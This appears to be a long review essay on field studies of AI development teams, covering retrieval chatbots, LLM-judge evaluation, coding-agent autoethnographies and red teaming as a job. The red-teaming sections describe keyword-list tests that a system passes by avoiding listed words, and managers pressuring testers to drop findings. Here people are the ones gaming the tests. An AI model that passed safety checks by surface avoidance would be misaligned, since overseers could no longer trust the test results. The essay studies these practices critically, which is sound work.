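Other observers had spent long periods with software teams before Jaton. Rosenberg published a three-year study of a company in 2007, and Takhteyev published a study of a project in Rio de Janeiro in 2012. Kitchin objected that both studies left the algorithms and what they do largely unexamined.

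Seaver's 2018 account of his fieldwork at a music recommendation company he calls Whisper has a similar gap. It describes how a new version of the radio software passed from Brad to the rest of the company, but the description comes from Brad, who explained his routine to Seaver one day. Seaver does not follow a particular change through these stages, so readers do not learn which settings Brad tried, which song sounded wrong or which version a colleague turned down.

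Seaver's main interest was in how technology companies organise people. Programmers have a saying, Conway's Law, that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. For example, four groups working on a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, will produce one that does the job in four passes. Seaver observes that technology companies now apply the saying in reverse and rearrange their staff to get the software they want. He treats it as the programmers' own rough theory. Testing it would require comparing teams with different structures, which a study of one company can't do.

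Jaton answers about half of Kitchin's objection. His 2017 article describes what went into the Group's algorithm, what it had to produce, who decided on both and how they measured success. It covers the calculation in between in only a few sentences about numerical features. His book covers the calculation more fully, with one part on programming and another on formulating. The rest of Kitchin's objection concerns what algorithms do once people use them. Jaton says early in the book that he will not address this, and the saliency project would have been a poor place to study it, since it led to a conference prize and, as far as he reports, no product.

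### Changing ideas of a summary

*Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) applies Jaton's approach to a system that people were already using. From October to December 2023, Yung-Hsuan Wu of the Graduate Institute in Geneva studied the AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. She made two trips to the laboratory in Belgrade and joined other meetings online. She recorded meetings with the participants' consent, read pieces of code and tried out the applications. In her notes she separated her observations from her interpretations, which makes the interpretations easier to check later.

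The laboratory was building a system to report on international conferences. One model transcribes the recording of a session, and others turn the transcript into summaries and a graph of how the ideas connect. Some versions also have a chatbot that answers questions about what the speakers said. The work had been going on for more than two years, so Wu had to reconstruct how it began.

She traces it to the foundation's director. In 1992 he had written a master's thesis on a rule-based AI system for assigning legal responsibility after international environmental accidents. He later argued in a book that "knowledge management" could make diplomats more efficient by passing information through a workflow and automating the routine parts. When the foundation began to experiment with AI reporting in 2020, he asked for such a workflow rather than a separate transcription or summarising tool.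 Each model's output therefore had to be in a format the next model could use. The laboratory also had to describe reporting as a series of fixed steps, which left out things a human reporter might do spontaneously, such as looking something up or emailing a panellist to ask what she meant.

The director's idea left open what a summary should contain. The laboratory's manager saw a conference session as a set of conversations and brought in a linguist. The linguist divided conversations into questions and answers and taught the team to recognise different types of question. To understand the answers, the team consulted a debater, who treated each answer as an argument with a key point and supporting facts. The developers then instructed the system to extract the key points and supporting evidence from each speaker's paragraphs and present the summary in that form.

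The foundation's lead reporter, however, needed to know what was new. While the laboratory was preparing for the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, she explained that she had covered the event for years and that its main messages hardly changed. A system can list the key points of a speech from the transcript alone, but to find the new ones it also needs a record of previous years. After the forum, the foundation started a project to compare speeches with those from previous years.

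Wu also changed the work. She joined the effort to help the summarising model recognise how one speaker's remarks related to another's. Drawing on the handful of conferences she had attended, she sketched flowcharts of a typical panel discussion and wrote a script that instructed the model to extract information accordingly. She acknowledges that her limited experience shaped the task. She is also assessing a process in which she took part.

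The retrieval problem arose in the chatbot, which used a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the transcripts into chunks, such as paragraphs, and converts each into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings lie close together. When a user asks what the United States said about cybersecurity, the system finds the chunks closest to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

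The manager worried about what a chunk leaves out. He often used the example of a sentence reporting that Donald Trump wants a wall on the southern border. If Trump was president at the time, this was probably the official position of the United States; otherwise it was his own opinion. It may not be clear from the paragraph whether he was president, and a search by similarity of meaning provides no other way to tell. In December 2023 the laboratory began a new round of experiments with other ways to retrieve and transform the text, but Wu's fieldwork ended before there were results.

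The chatbot already had a button that displayed the paragraphs behind each answer, and Wu counts this as a remedy, since users can check the answer. The button would expose an invented quotation, but it would not help much with the manager's example, because a user can't tell from the paragraph about the wall whether Trump was in office.

### Testing Wu's claim about ethics

The manager always described the retrieval problem as one of performance, but a chatbot that presents a politician's opinion as his country's policy misleads the people who rely on it. Wu argues that he was therefore dealing with an ethical problem when he tried to fix the performance. She also makes the stronger claim that nobody can meaningfully separate technical from ethical concerns, because every design decision is both technical and ethical.

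Wu's argument is convincing for the retrieval problem, although her example of the error came from the manager and she doesn't report how often the chatbot made it. The argument is less convincing as a claim about every design decision, which one case could not establish. Wu also moves quickly from showing that a choice reflected somebody's values to suggesting that it shaped what the system did. To show that a choice changed the outcome, a researcher has to say what users would have received if the team had chosen differently.

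The debater passes this test best. The debater advised looking for key points and supporting facts, and the team built the summaries in that form. The linguist's types of question are harder to find in the instructions Wu describes. The lead reporter changed the research plans, but Wu does not show that the summaries changed during her fieldwork. Wu also doesn't report whether the laboratory kept her script or what difference it made. The director's interest in knowledge management may well explain why every part had to fit together. But transcribing a meeting and then summarising the transcript is an obvious design, and a director without a thesis on AI might have ordered something similar.

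Wu could have tested some of this fairly easily. The team could have run one transcript through the same model three times, once with the debater's scheme, once with her flowchart and once with a plain request for a summary. Readers could then have seen which differences mattered. Wu also proposes that organisations keep ethnographic audit trails of such decisions, and a few side-by-side outputs would make those records much more useful.

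Keeping the technical and ethical questions apart is also useful in practice. A team that treats retrieval purely as a performance problem will try to reduce the number of wrong answers. A team that also asks who suffers from the errors may find that the chatbot handles long speeches by large countries well but garbles the one short statement of a small island state. Fixing that might barely change the average score, so the first team would have little reason to do it, but it would matter a great deal to a foundation that exists to support small states.

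### Two teams in a Norwegian financial firm

Jaton and Wu each focused on the people building the system. Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, also observed the people who would have to take it over. They studied a Norwegian banking and insurance company with about 2,300 employees from October 2025 to March 2026. They held 18 interviews with 15 people, observed ten meetings and spent ten days in the office with each of two teams.

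Team Innovate was a temporary team of seven, building an AI system to read documents in insurance cases and partly automate how those cases were handled. Team Local, with about ten members, would eventually own the system and already maintained the software it had to fit into. Management kept Team Innovate free of maintenance work so that it could keep experimenting, and its members liked the arrangement.

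The arrangement also caused most of their difficulties. Team Innovate could not change Team Local's code until Team Local had reviewed the change, and one developer was stuck waiting for approval. Team Local had not put the project on its own roadmap, and one of its members said they might get to spend ten percent of their time on AI if they were lucky. When an AI component went into an application that the company's advisers used every day, the advisers noticed disruptions. The product managers had been holding status meetings, but the developers had hardly spoken to one another directly. When Team Local moved to the floor just below, one member said it might as well have been another city.

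The study also has a clear example of a design choice determined by a company rule that the team could not change. The data scientists wrote in the programming language Python, but the company's security arrangements and standards existed only for Java, a conflict that eleven of the fifteen interviewees mentioned. One AI system was complete in Python, and its makers thought it was ready for use, but a review rejected it and someone had to translate it into Java. An observer who recorded only the team's own discussions could easily have attributed the choice of Java to personal preference.

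Stray and colleagues analysed their material differently from Jaton. They used qualitative coding, which means labelling passages of notes and transcripts by theme. They took their first labels from an existing model of effective teamwork and added new ones for passages the model didn't cover. Researchers who start from a model may find only what it contains, but they can also spot exceptions more easily. According to the model, members of a good team should be able to stand in for one another. The specialists in Team Innovate mostly couldn't, and they seemed to manage because each knew what the others were good at.

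The evidence that the team managed well comes largely from the team itself and the managers responsible for it. The researchers also gained access through someone in Team Innovate, which they tried to offset by interviewing people in both teams and at several levels of management. A more serious limit is that their fieldwork ended before the planned handover, so they acknowledge that they can describe only the conditions for adoption, not whether it worked. But they still call their seven recommendations "success factors", which is premature before anyone knows whether Team Local accepted the system.

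### When coding agents write the code

The Norwegian study is about AI that a team builds into a product, which Stray and colleagues distinguish from the AI tools programmers use in their own work. The study therefore doesn't show how observation would have to change when coding agents write much of a team's code.

Coding agents should make some of this observation easier. Jaton had to sit beside a programmer to catch a version before it disappeared, whereas the log of an agent's session can preserve each failed attempt in order. A log is less helpful for studying the people. It may contain the agent's stated reason for a change, which need not be the actual cause, and it won't show whether the programmer who approved the change read it carefully. Programmers' first-person accounts can supply some of this information. An observer would also want to be present when people write the agent's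 instructions and review its work, and to note what they skip. Review was already a bottleneck between the two Norwegian teams, and agents that produce code faster than people can read it would increase the pressure on it.

The amount of material would also be a problem. METR's investigators at OpenAI had more transcripts than they could read themselves. A fieldworker who wanted to follow a course of action as closely as Jaton did would have to choose a few sessions to read in full, without knowing beforehand which contained the decision that mattered.

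## How development teams decide that a system is good enough

Jaton's colleagues could score their algorithm against pictures they had already labelled. Somebody also has to decide when a chatbot's replies are good enough, but the team building it usually has no such set of correct answers, because a question can have many good replies and the same model may answer it differently each time.

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Annalisa Szymanski watched one team work on this question from June to August 2025. A project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer at a private American university were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise university teachers on matters such as student engagement. The university's teaching centre, whose consultants already gave this kind of advice in person, supplied the domain experts and a scholar who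 set the project's goals.

Szymanski joined the daily half-hour meetings, read the team's Slack channels and email, and sometimes helped to run sessions with the experts. Szymanski commented when colleagues asked, but took on no deliverables and tried to stay out of final design decisions. The observations came to 70.8 hours, about six hours a week, and Szymanski wrote them up the same day under fixed headings, including decision points, rationales and trade-offs. The study also draws on draft criteria, chatbot outputs and scores, and on interviews near the end with the developers, the scholar and several consultants. Szymanski had already researched how to involve experts in evaluating language models. That background must have made the discussions easier to follow, and may have made expert judgment seem the natural standard.

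### Workarounds for missing data

The team wanted what it called "gold standard" conversations, both to train the model and to judge its replies. The centre's daily consultations were the obvious source, but recording them would have meant asking for consent and making extra work for the consultants, and teachers might have spoken less freely. The project manager decided not to press for recordings. The developers then staged a few consultations with four people who had taught, but found the transcripts too few and too full of fillers to be much use.

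Next they tried a simulator, a chatbot that played a teacher with a problem. They paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies to it and collected more than 130 dialogues. This suited the software engineer, who expected people to write more when they typed, and InstructAI's users would be typing too. But the dialogues were less like real consultations. One consultant told Szymanski that teachers sometimes arrive in a vulnerable state and need help that won't endanger their careers, a risk the simulated teacher didn't face. Another did only two or three conversations at a time because the problems kept repeating, and chose the more interesting ones.

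The collection was still too small for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples), so the team augmented it with 1,000 synthetic dialogues generated in the style of the experts' dialogues. The team did not have time to check these directly and examined only the replies of the model trained on them. A bad reply might therefore have come from an expert's advice, the synthetic dialogues or the model itself.

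### From an expert's remark to a score

The developers drafted their first evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice and found the result generic. The project manager guessed that such criteria would rate about six out of ten and that experts could raise them to nine, but nobody measured this. The team then held three ninety-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve the draft. It planned to give the finished criteria to an "LLM judge", a language model that scores another model's replies, so that the experts would not have to read every reply.

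Szymanski and colleagues describe how an expert's remark became a criterion, though they do not quote a finished one. An expert who disliked a reply first had to turn the objection into a statement about replies in general. Several found this confusing and kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead of how to improve the rules for judging it. The statement then went into the judge's instructions, often with a clearer description or a revised scale. If the judge's score still looked wrong, the expert could reword the statement. But the team had no way to rerun the judge during the workshop, so the experts made mostly small edits and could not see whether these helped. One consultant asked for a way to rerun it.

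The team then asked experts to rate some replies as a check on the judge. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also tried different prompts for the judge until its rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' ratings. Adding a line to the prompt could still change the scores.

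By this point the developers were relying on a number instead of the expert's reasons, and they had become the main check on that number. This was defensible, since a handful of consultants with other jobs could not have rated everything. But when developers both rate the replies and adjust the judge, close agreement between their ratings and the judge's shows only that the judge matches the developers' idea of an expert. The team could have tested that idea with little extra work by asking the consultants to rate a small random sample at the end.

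The team's way of choosing among the criteria is harder to defend. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, the technical lead thought the criterion might not be important, and the team tried another that better separated its chatbot from a standard GPT model. That makes sense for comparing two models but is a poor way to decide whether either is safe to use. For example, a chatbot might score perfectly in almost every reply on a rule against repeating what a teacher had said in confidence, but a single breach could still matter enormously. Choosing criteria after seeing the scores also makes it easy to favour one's own system, though nothing in the study suggests that the team meant to.

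For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One of them, who worked on the governance of case-management software at a large company, had called a meeting to find out what her colleagues meant by quality. Some meant the user's experience, and others meant something else entirely. They settled on the criterion of "groundedness", which is whether an answer rests on the documents the customer provided. The product managers understood it best, and it was the option people "were rejecting the least". She also reported that colleagues had given up on relevance because it was too hard to measure.

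A language model then checked whether the chatbot's answers agreed with the information the system retrieved. This check was narrower than what was agreed at the meeting. If the search step picks the wrong passage from the customer's documents, an answer can agree with that passage and still be wrong. The diplomatic foundation's chatbot had the same risk.

When she asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, the best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish the quality a team cares about, the way it measures that quality and the level it will accept. This team had negotiated a quality and a way to measure it but no acceptable level, so it could not base a decision on the score.

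Seventeen of the 19 had some trouble turning results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues mainly blame vague feedback and the difficulty of tracing a low score to the prompt, the search step or the model. That explanation fits many of their cases. For example, a young Black woman told a team testing a training chatbot that it sounded patronising. None of the developers had noticed this, and they could not tell from her remark what to change. The groundedness case looks different because, although better diagnosis would have helped the engineers repair the product, somebody still had to be willing to say what score would stop it.

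### Trust and ownership

The consultants who helped with InstructAI did so out of curiosity, for the pay, and because they trusted the university. They said they would have felt less comfortable giving their expertise to a company. One, a self-described AI sceptic, was glad to take part for that reason. Another looked forward to telling teachers about a tool made by people the consultant knew personally. This is a good reason to take part, but it means some of the people who set the standard expected to recommend the product.

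Trust did not remove the worry about ownership. One consultant said the simulator was trying to take their job, and "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". The team used the dialogues within its approved terms. But after the team modelled synthetic conversations on them and trained on the result, nobody could trace a piece of advice to the person who gave it.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that say whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, along with agreed limits on reuse and perhaps authorship for the experts. A form alone would not have been enough here, because the team decided on augmentation only after seeing how few dialogues the experts had produced. They also suggest going back to the experts at regular intervals, which would better cover such later decisions but would take more of the experts' time, which the team had been trying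 to save.

### Releasing after a quick look

Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues (2026), in *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features*, interviewed eight engineers who build applications on language models and asked how each decided that the output was "good enough". Unlike InstructAI's developers, who had a plan for evaluation, the engineers without a background in machine learning often did no systematic evaluation before release. They tried the prototype by hand, shipped it, and waited for usage figures and complaints.

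The explanation is fairly convincing. Engineers who train a model need a dataset and a measure of success anyway, so they have most of a test before they finish. Engineers who rent a ready-made model skip the training, and nothing else in their work requires them to assemble a test set. Sokolov and colleagues had an interest in finding this gap, because they work for JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and were building a product to fill it. But the company's larger survey is consistent with their finding. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 58% said they tested AI features manually, while 23% said they built automated evaluation pipelines.

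Whether these engineers skipped evaluation depends partly on what counts as evaluation. Twelve of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed started with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system and noticed how the answers felt. Van der Maden and colleagues regard this as a necessary adaptation to language models, while Sokolov and colleagues see it as a habit that better tools should replace. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud, and scored each one in a gigantic spreadsheet. She called this vibes, but unlike an engineer who glanced at ten answers and moved on, she could repeat her test when the model changed.

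Reading the output is probably the only way to judge whether dialogue sounds like a real person. It works much less well for software that summarises medical consultations, where one wrong word can overturn a whole report, as another interviewee pointed out. Even a careful check may come too late for problems to be fixed. A data scientist said that when problems surfaced near the end of development, everybody decided to release the product and deal with them later, and then nobody paid for the repairs.

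### Red teaming as a job

Red teaming means probing a model for harmful behaviour. Doing it well creates problems for colleagues, and the organisation decides how much of this it will tolerate. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. Eleven said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release.

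A serious finding at that stage means rework and delay. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defending blue team ought to win to avoid trouble later. Another said that his team exposed a flaw in a weather-prediction system that the defenders could not repair, and that furious leaders ordered the testers to stop. Testers often had little standing to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman who worked at an e-commerce company said that managers there gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained or left.

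Incentives also affected what the testers looked for. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the system would reproduce them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. A system can pass such a test by avoiding the words, even if it harms users in other ways. An engineer at the e-commerce company said that regulators would go after the worst offender, so the company aimed to be the second least compliant.

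Ren and colleagues heard mostly from testers and rarely from the managers who overruled them. The people who stopped the weather test may have had reasons that the tester didn't know or didn't mention. The study is therefore better evidence of how testers experience red teaming than of why leaders act as they do. Still, testing earlier would reduce the conflict whatever the leaders' motives, because a flaw is easier to fix before the design has settled. In several workplaces, the same people already found problems and proposed the repairs. This gets findings to the engineers quickly, although one interviewee thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model became predictable.

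Many red teamers start from collections of test prompts that other people have made. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets, 15 of them doctoral students. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited accepted, so the study covers university research better than it covers companies.

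Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, and usually adopted someone else's definition of harm as a result. Those definitions can depend on quite personal choices. One participant focused on illegal advice because he thought it more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used collection because he disagreed with the labels. A team working on stigma kept the examples that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Each decision makes sense for its own project, but the next team to download the examples may treat them as a general account of what is harmful. None of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and similarly argue that organisers'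 instructions limit the harms a test can reveal.

The scoring has the same problem as InstructAI's. One competition run by a participant produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read, so researchers use language models as judges. One researcher complained that a judge could give the same prompt different scores. People also disagree. Another researcher was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because his home country and the country where he worked had different laws on it.

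### What teams say and what they do

Apart from Szymanski's fieldwork, nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies keep their red teaming confidential and academics keep theirs quiet until publication. They also argue that observation is poor at bringing out people's reasons, but this argument is weaker because Szymanski regularly asked developers about a decision just after the meeting where they made it. To discourage idealised memories, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about particular choices in it.

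InstructAI's team departed from what it said in one important respect. The project manager told Szymanski that it was important to "trust human involvement more", but developers and a language model ended up doing most of the rating. An interviewer who asked only about the team's principles could have heard a sincere but inaccurate account of an evaluation led by experts. The developers were open about the change and said they made it because of the time expert ratings took. Rheams found a clearer mismatch at Atlassian between how engineers rated the drafts and how they used them.

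Anonymous interviews can reveal things that an observer would miss, sometimes including things that reflect badly on the people interviewed. The engineer who said her company aimed to be second least compliant would probably not have said so in front of her manager, and a boss is unlikely to hint at who should win while a visiting researcher takes notes. Interviews are much less reliable for judging how often such things happen, because people remember the dramatic cases and describe them from their own point of view.

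Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, combined 26 interviews with participant observation of red teaming at three public events. One of their conclusions, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, is that red teaming can be more useful while a system is in development than after it is finished, which agrees with what the testers in China said. But researchers can learn little at public events about how a company treats an unwelcome finding shortly before launch.

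Researchers can also check a team's account against written records. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the code, documentation and tests in the repositories of AI agents. Such records can show that a team that talks about automated testing has published no tests. They seldom show whether anyone read a failed result and released the system anyway. To find that out, a researcher would need to ask a team how it decides, attend the meeting where it decides, and compare both with the records. Szymanski came closest, but the fieldwork ended before InstructAI was deployed, so the study does not include the decision to release it.

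## Studying one's own programming

Florian Jaton could barely follow his colleagues' coding until he took on a small programming project himself. In reflexive code production, researchers go further by studying their own choices as they write a program. They don't need a company's permission, and they are present for every decision.

Kitchin classes the method as autoethnography. He wants researchers to analyse how they explored the task, developed ideas and revised the code, and how laws, institutions, money and expected users affected this work. He does not set out a procedure, but a workable one has four steps:

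1. Choose a task that leaves room for judgment. Putting numbers in order is a poor choice, because everybody agrees on the right answer.
2. Log each decision when making it, with the date, the alternatives and the reason for rejecting them. The entry should come before the program's results, because almost any choice looks sensible once it has worked.
3. Keep every version. Programmers usually do this with Git, software that stores a project's files and their history in a "repository", as a series of dated changes called "commits".
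4. Read the log beside the versions and mark each place where something outside the program affected it, such as a missing column in the data, a client's wish or a deadline. Then change that choice and run the program again.

### Counting ghost estates

Kitchin's count of Ireland's ghost estates, a real project, shows why the last step matters. He defined a ghost estate as one with 10 or more houses, over 50% of them vacant or under construction. He mentions 5 or 20 houses, and 10% or 20%, as other thresholds a programmer might pick. The last three columns of the table below apply his rule and two alternatives to eight invented estates.

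| Invented estate | Houses | Vacant | Unfinished | Vacant or unfinished | 10+ houses, over 50% | 5+ houses, over 20% | 20+ houses, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | no | yes | no |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 88% | no | yes | no |
| C | 10 | 3 | 2 | 50% | no | yes | no |
| D | 12 | 4 | 4 | 67% | yes | yes | no |
| E | 20 | 2 | 1 | 15% | no | no | no |
| F | 24 | 6 | 9 | 63% | yes | yes | yes |
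| G | 40 | 14 | 4 | 45% | no | yes | no |
| H | 60 | 6 | 30 | 60% | yes | yes | yes |
| **Ghost estates** | | | | | **3** | **7** | **2** |

The same houses yield three, seven or two ghost estates, depending on the rule. Small changes in wording also affect the count. Exactly half of estate C is vacant or unfinished, so changing "over 50%" to "at least 50%" would raise Kitchin's count to four. Estate G has 18 vacant or unfinished houses but isn't a ghost estate, while F is one with 15. The rule also treats a house under construction like an abandoned one, even though H is an ordinary building site if its builders are on schedule. If the programmer leaves unfinished houses out of the rule, no estate in the table qualifies.

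None of these versions contains a programming error. The finished code would contain `houses >= 10` and `share > 0.5`, with no record of why the programmer chose these thresholds. A log might show that the programmer took the figure of 10 from a ministry's definition, chose it because smaller estates cluttered the map, or simply picked a round number.

A programmer who sets a threshold at a round number also decides whether to log that choice. Kitchin concedes that researchers find it hard to get enough distance from their own work, and that the method leaves out whatever they do without being aware of it. Running the code with other values helps a little, because it shows which choices change the count, including those the programmer gave no thought. But it can't recover a reason that nobody noticed at the time.

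Kitchin also warns that programmers who watch themselves may work differently. Someone who has to justify every threshold in writing will probably choose thresholds more carefully than usual. Researchers could get some idea of the difference by comparing the new program with ones they wrote before they considered studying themselves.

### A walk through Oxford

Malte Ziewitz, who works in science and technology studies at Cornell University, carried out an experiment of this kind without a computer. For *A not quite random walk* (Ziewitz, 2017), he and a companion walked around Oxford without a map or GPS. At each junction, they chose a direction using an algorithm, a set of simple rules they had made up on the spot.

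The article won a prize from the American Sociological Association's section on ethnomethodology and conversation analysis. According to the committee's announcement, ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020), the walkers used the rules to make sense of situations they had not foreseen, and modified the rules to keep them workable. Some rules that seemed neutral led to ethical dilemmas. Following the rules also relieved the two of the need to discuss what each wanted, and took away the opportunity to do so.

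Suppose, for example, that the rule is to take the second turning on the left, and the second turning is a gated lane. The two walkers have to interpret the rule by deciding whether a gated lane counts as a turning. If they add "public roads only", they have repaired it. When they end up beside a ring road, either of them can say that the algorithm brought them there, although they decided what it meant only a few minutes earlier. Kitchin, who read a draft from 2011, writes that the rules kept shifting through "deferred accountability", which fits this habit of holding the rules responsible. He adds that the task also changed as Ziewitz worked out how to do it.

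The idea behind the walk comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology founded by Harold Garfinkel. Ethnomethodologists study the everyday methods people use to make sense of a situation and to make their own conduct understandable to others. No rule states everything a person needs to know to apply it, so people use their judgment as cases come up and afterwards describe what they did as following the rule. They usually do this too smoothly for anyone to notice, so Garfinkel devised exercises he called tutorial cases, which disturb a routine enough to make the methods noticeable. Ziewitz modelled the walk on these exercises.

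He therefore treats "algorithm" as a figure people use to make sense of what they observe, rather than as a technical object to uncover. A researcher who follows him asks what people achieve by calling an event algorithmic. On the walk, the two people could attribute a wrong turn to the algorithm rather than to a choice either of them had made. This approach is close to Seaver's remark that an algorithm is whatever someone says it is, but it is more useful in the field because a researcher can record when people bring up the algorithm and what they use it to explain.

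The walk shows more about how people write and repair instructions than about how a computer carries them out. Walkers can decide at the gate that a lane doesn't count, whereas a conventional program does what its code specifies, even if the programmer never thought of gates. According to ASA EMCA, the article opens the black box of the algorithm and puts people inside, but that goes too far for ordinary software.

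The example was also only a walk, a toy task that puts the programmer under few of the pressures examined in step 4, whereas researchers mostly want to understand programs that affect people's lives. Kitchin suggests writing code for open-source software that other people use, or joining a commercial project openly as a programmer, probably under a non-disclosure agreement. The researcher could then compare what they meant the code to do with how it affected its users. He cites Ellen Ullman, who wrote in 1997 about developing software and how the work had changed over her career.

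### Twelve weeks with a coding agent

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week project by one of its authors, a software engineering professor called the Subject. He or she built a system that repairs accessibility problems in slides and other documents, for instance by adding descriptions of images. American law required large public universities to make their digital teaching materials accessible to people with disabilities by April 2026, a deadline the government later extended by a year. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, while the Subject set the goals, directed the architecture and decided what to release. People at several institutions used the system.

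During the work he wrote 88 field notes, each about an episode that seemed important. The team wrote a memo on each episode, covering what triggered it, how the Subject interpreted it, what he did, and how this affected the agents' later work. He then led the writing of a codebook, the set of rules for labelling the incidents, and revised it until it stabilised after 11 iterations. Language models tidied the notes, suggested themes and searched the repository for matching evidence, but the authors made the final decisions on interpretation.

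Of the 88 incidents, 72 yielded an engineering lesson. In 35 of these the Subject dealt with controls, such as automatic checks that catch a mistake, and in 20 with architecture that made a mistake impossible. In one case, the boundaries between parts of the program kept eroding. He had other agents audit the code, but this was expensive and inconsistent, and the program soon became too big for one agent to read. He then described each part in a formal catalogue that ordinary software could check, and gradually replaced the auditing agents. Davis and colleagues call this process "governance conversion". Fast work by agents exposes a recurring kind of failure, and the engineer recognises it and turns the remedy into a lasting control.

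A second author relabelled ten of the incidents without seeing the Subject's labels. The two agreed on the broad class in all ten cases, the category in six out of seven, and the finest layer of labels in five out of seven. So a colleague could apply the codebook to the notes. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), an engineer's autoethnography about a personalised AI agent, only one person labelled the chat records, although the paper sensibly makes no claims about how often anything happened.

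Agreement about the notes cannot show what the Subject left out of them, so Davis and colleagues also used the repository, whose 18,662 commits recorded changes whether or not the Subject found them memorable. But they mainly traced themes from the notes back to the commits. A harder test would have been to start with a random sample of commits and count how many important changes had no note.

To get some distance from the work, the Subject gave four talks about it over six weeks. He had to put his intuitions into words, but the audiences were uncritical, according to the paper. Bringing in someone with different experience probably helps more. Ren, McDowell and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Perspectives*, describe a "trio-ethnography" in which two university teachers discussed how students use AI for programming and then interviewed a student. One teacher had believed that students simply pasted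 in AI-generated answers. The student described taking notes afterwards and practising until the solution came from "muscle memory", which the teacher could not have seen in the submitted code. However, the student had good reason to sound diligent when talking to two teachers. For the accessibility system, the equivalent might be a programmer who had to maintain the code after the Subject left.

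The research question also affected how he worked. He read almost none of the code, because he wanted to test whether its quality could hold up without human inspection. That is a reasonable experiment, but it makes the case weaker evidence of how engineers normally work with agents. Not reading the code also limited what he could know about the result. He converted a front end of about 100,000 lines to another programming language in two days, with no defects observed under the project's own checks. Those checks could find only the kinds of defects he had anticipated. Users had already reported documents that passed accessibility checkers even though repairs had changed the documents' meaning.

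The first-person method was much better at showing how the work affected him. Davis and colleagues report obsessive use of the tools, neglected relationships and physical strain from long sessions. Seven of the 88 incidents concerned his feelings. A repository would not contain this information, and an interviewer might well not have heard about it.

### A ledger of 118 failures

A more recent study, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), relies less on the programmer's impressions. It examines a repository of documents and scripts that he used for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited the repository every day. For six weeks from 4 September 2026, his policy was to log every repeatable agent failure with its fix and the reason for it.

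Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then searched the commits, logs, audit reports and his diary, with help from Claude Sonnet 5.5, and compiled a ledger of 118 failures. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, categorised them again without access to the first labels. It worked mainly from the first model's summaries, however, so if a summary misdescribed a failure, both models could have assigned the same wrong label. He settled 49 disagreements himself and checked 30 entries by hand. The design, which he calls autobiographical, is closer to a study of records than to ethnography, because the ledger contains little about how he understood the work at the time.

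The figures also depend heavily on how hard he looked. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 of the 118 failures, but he recorded 35 of those 48 after running two full audits on a single day. Without that day, the category makes up 13 of 83. The figures also leave out mistakes he corrected in conversation with an agent but did not log.

The logging changed what he was studying, and more directly than Kitchin had in mind. Under the same policy, he had to turn any mistake that might recur into a written rule or an automatic check. The agents loaded the main rule file at the start of every session, so his observations became instructions to them and could change their behaviour as well as his own. That file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. One fix, a timer that synchronised files in the background, caused new conflicts while agents were working.

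The best part of the study is an experiment that a diary can't replace. For each of five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the repository as it stood just before the fix, and added the fix to one of them. He then gave an agent the original task three times in each copy. All thirty runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in computing. Wu's study of the diplomatic foundation had no such comparison.

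The fix clearly mattered in one case. When the agent added a new skill (a file of instructions for a particular task), it left outdated skill counts elsewhere in the documentation in all three runs without the check. With the check, it corrected the counts in both runs it completed. Three other failures did not occur with or without their fixes, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons can remain in place after the failures that prompted them have stopped occurring.

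The evidence for this is thin, as he largely acknowledges. One of the three fixes was a check for em-dashes in cover letters, but a written ban on em-dashes stayed in both copies. Another was a guard against a destructive command the agent never tried. That leaves one case, in which he removed a written rule and the agent still did the right thing in all three runs. An agent that made the mistake in one run out of five would pass that test about half the time.

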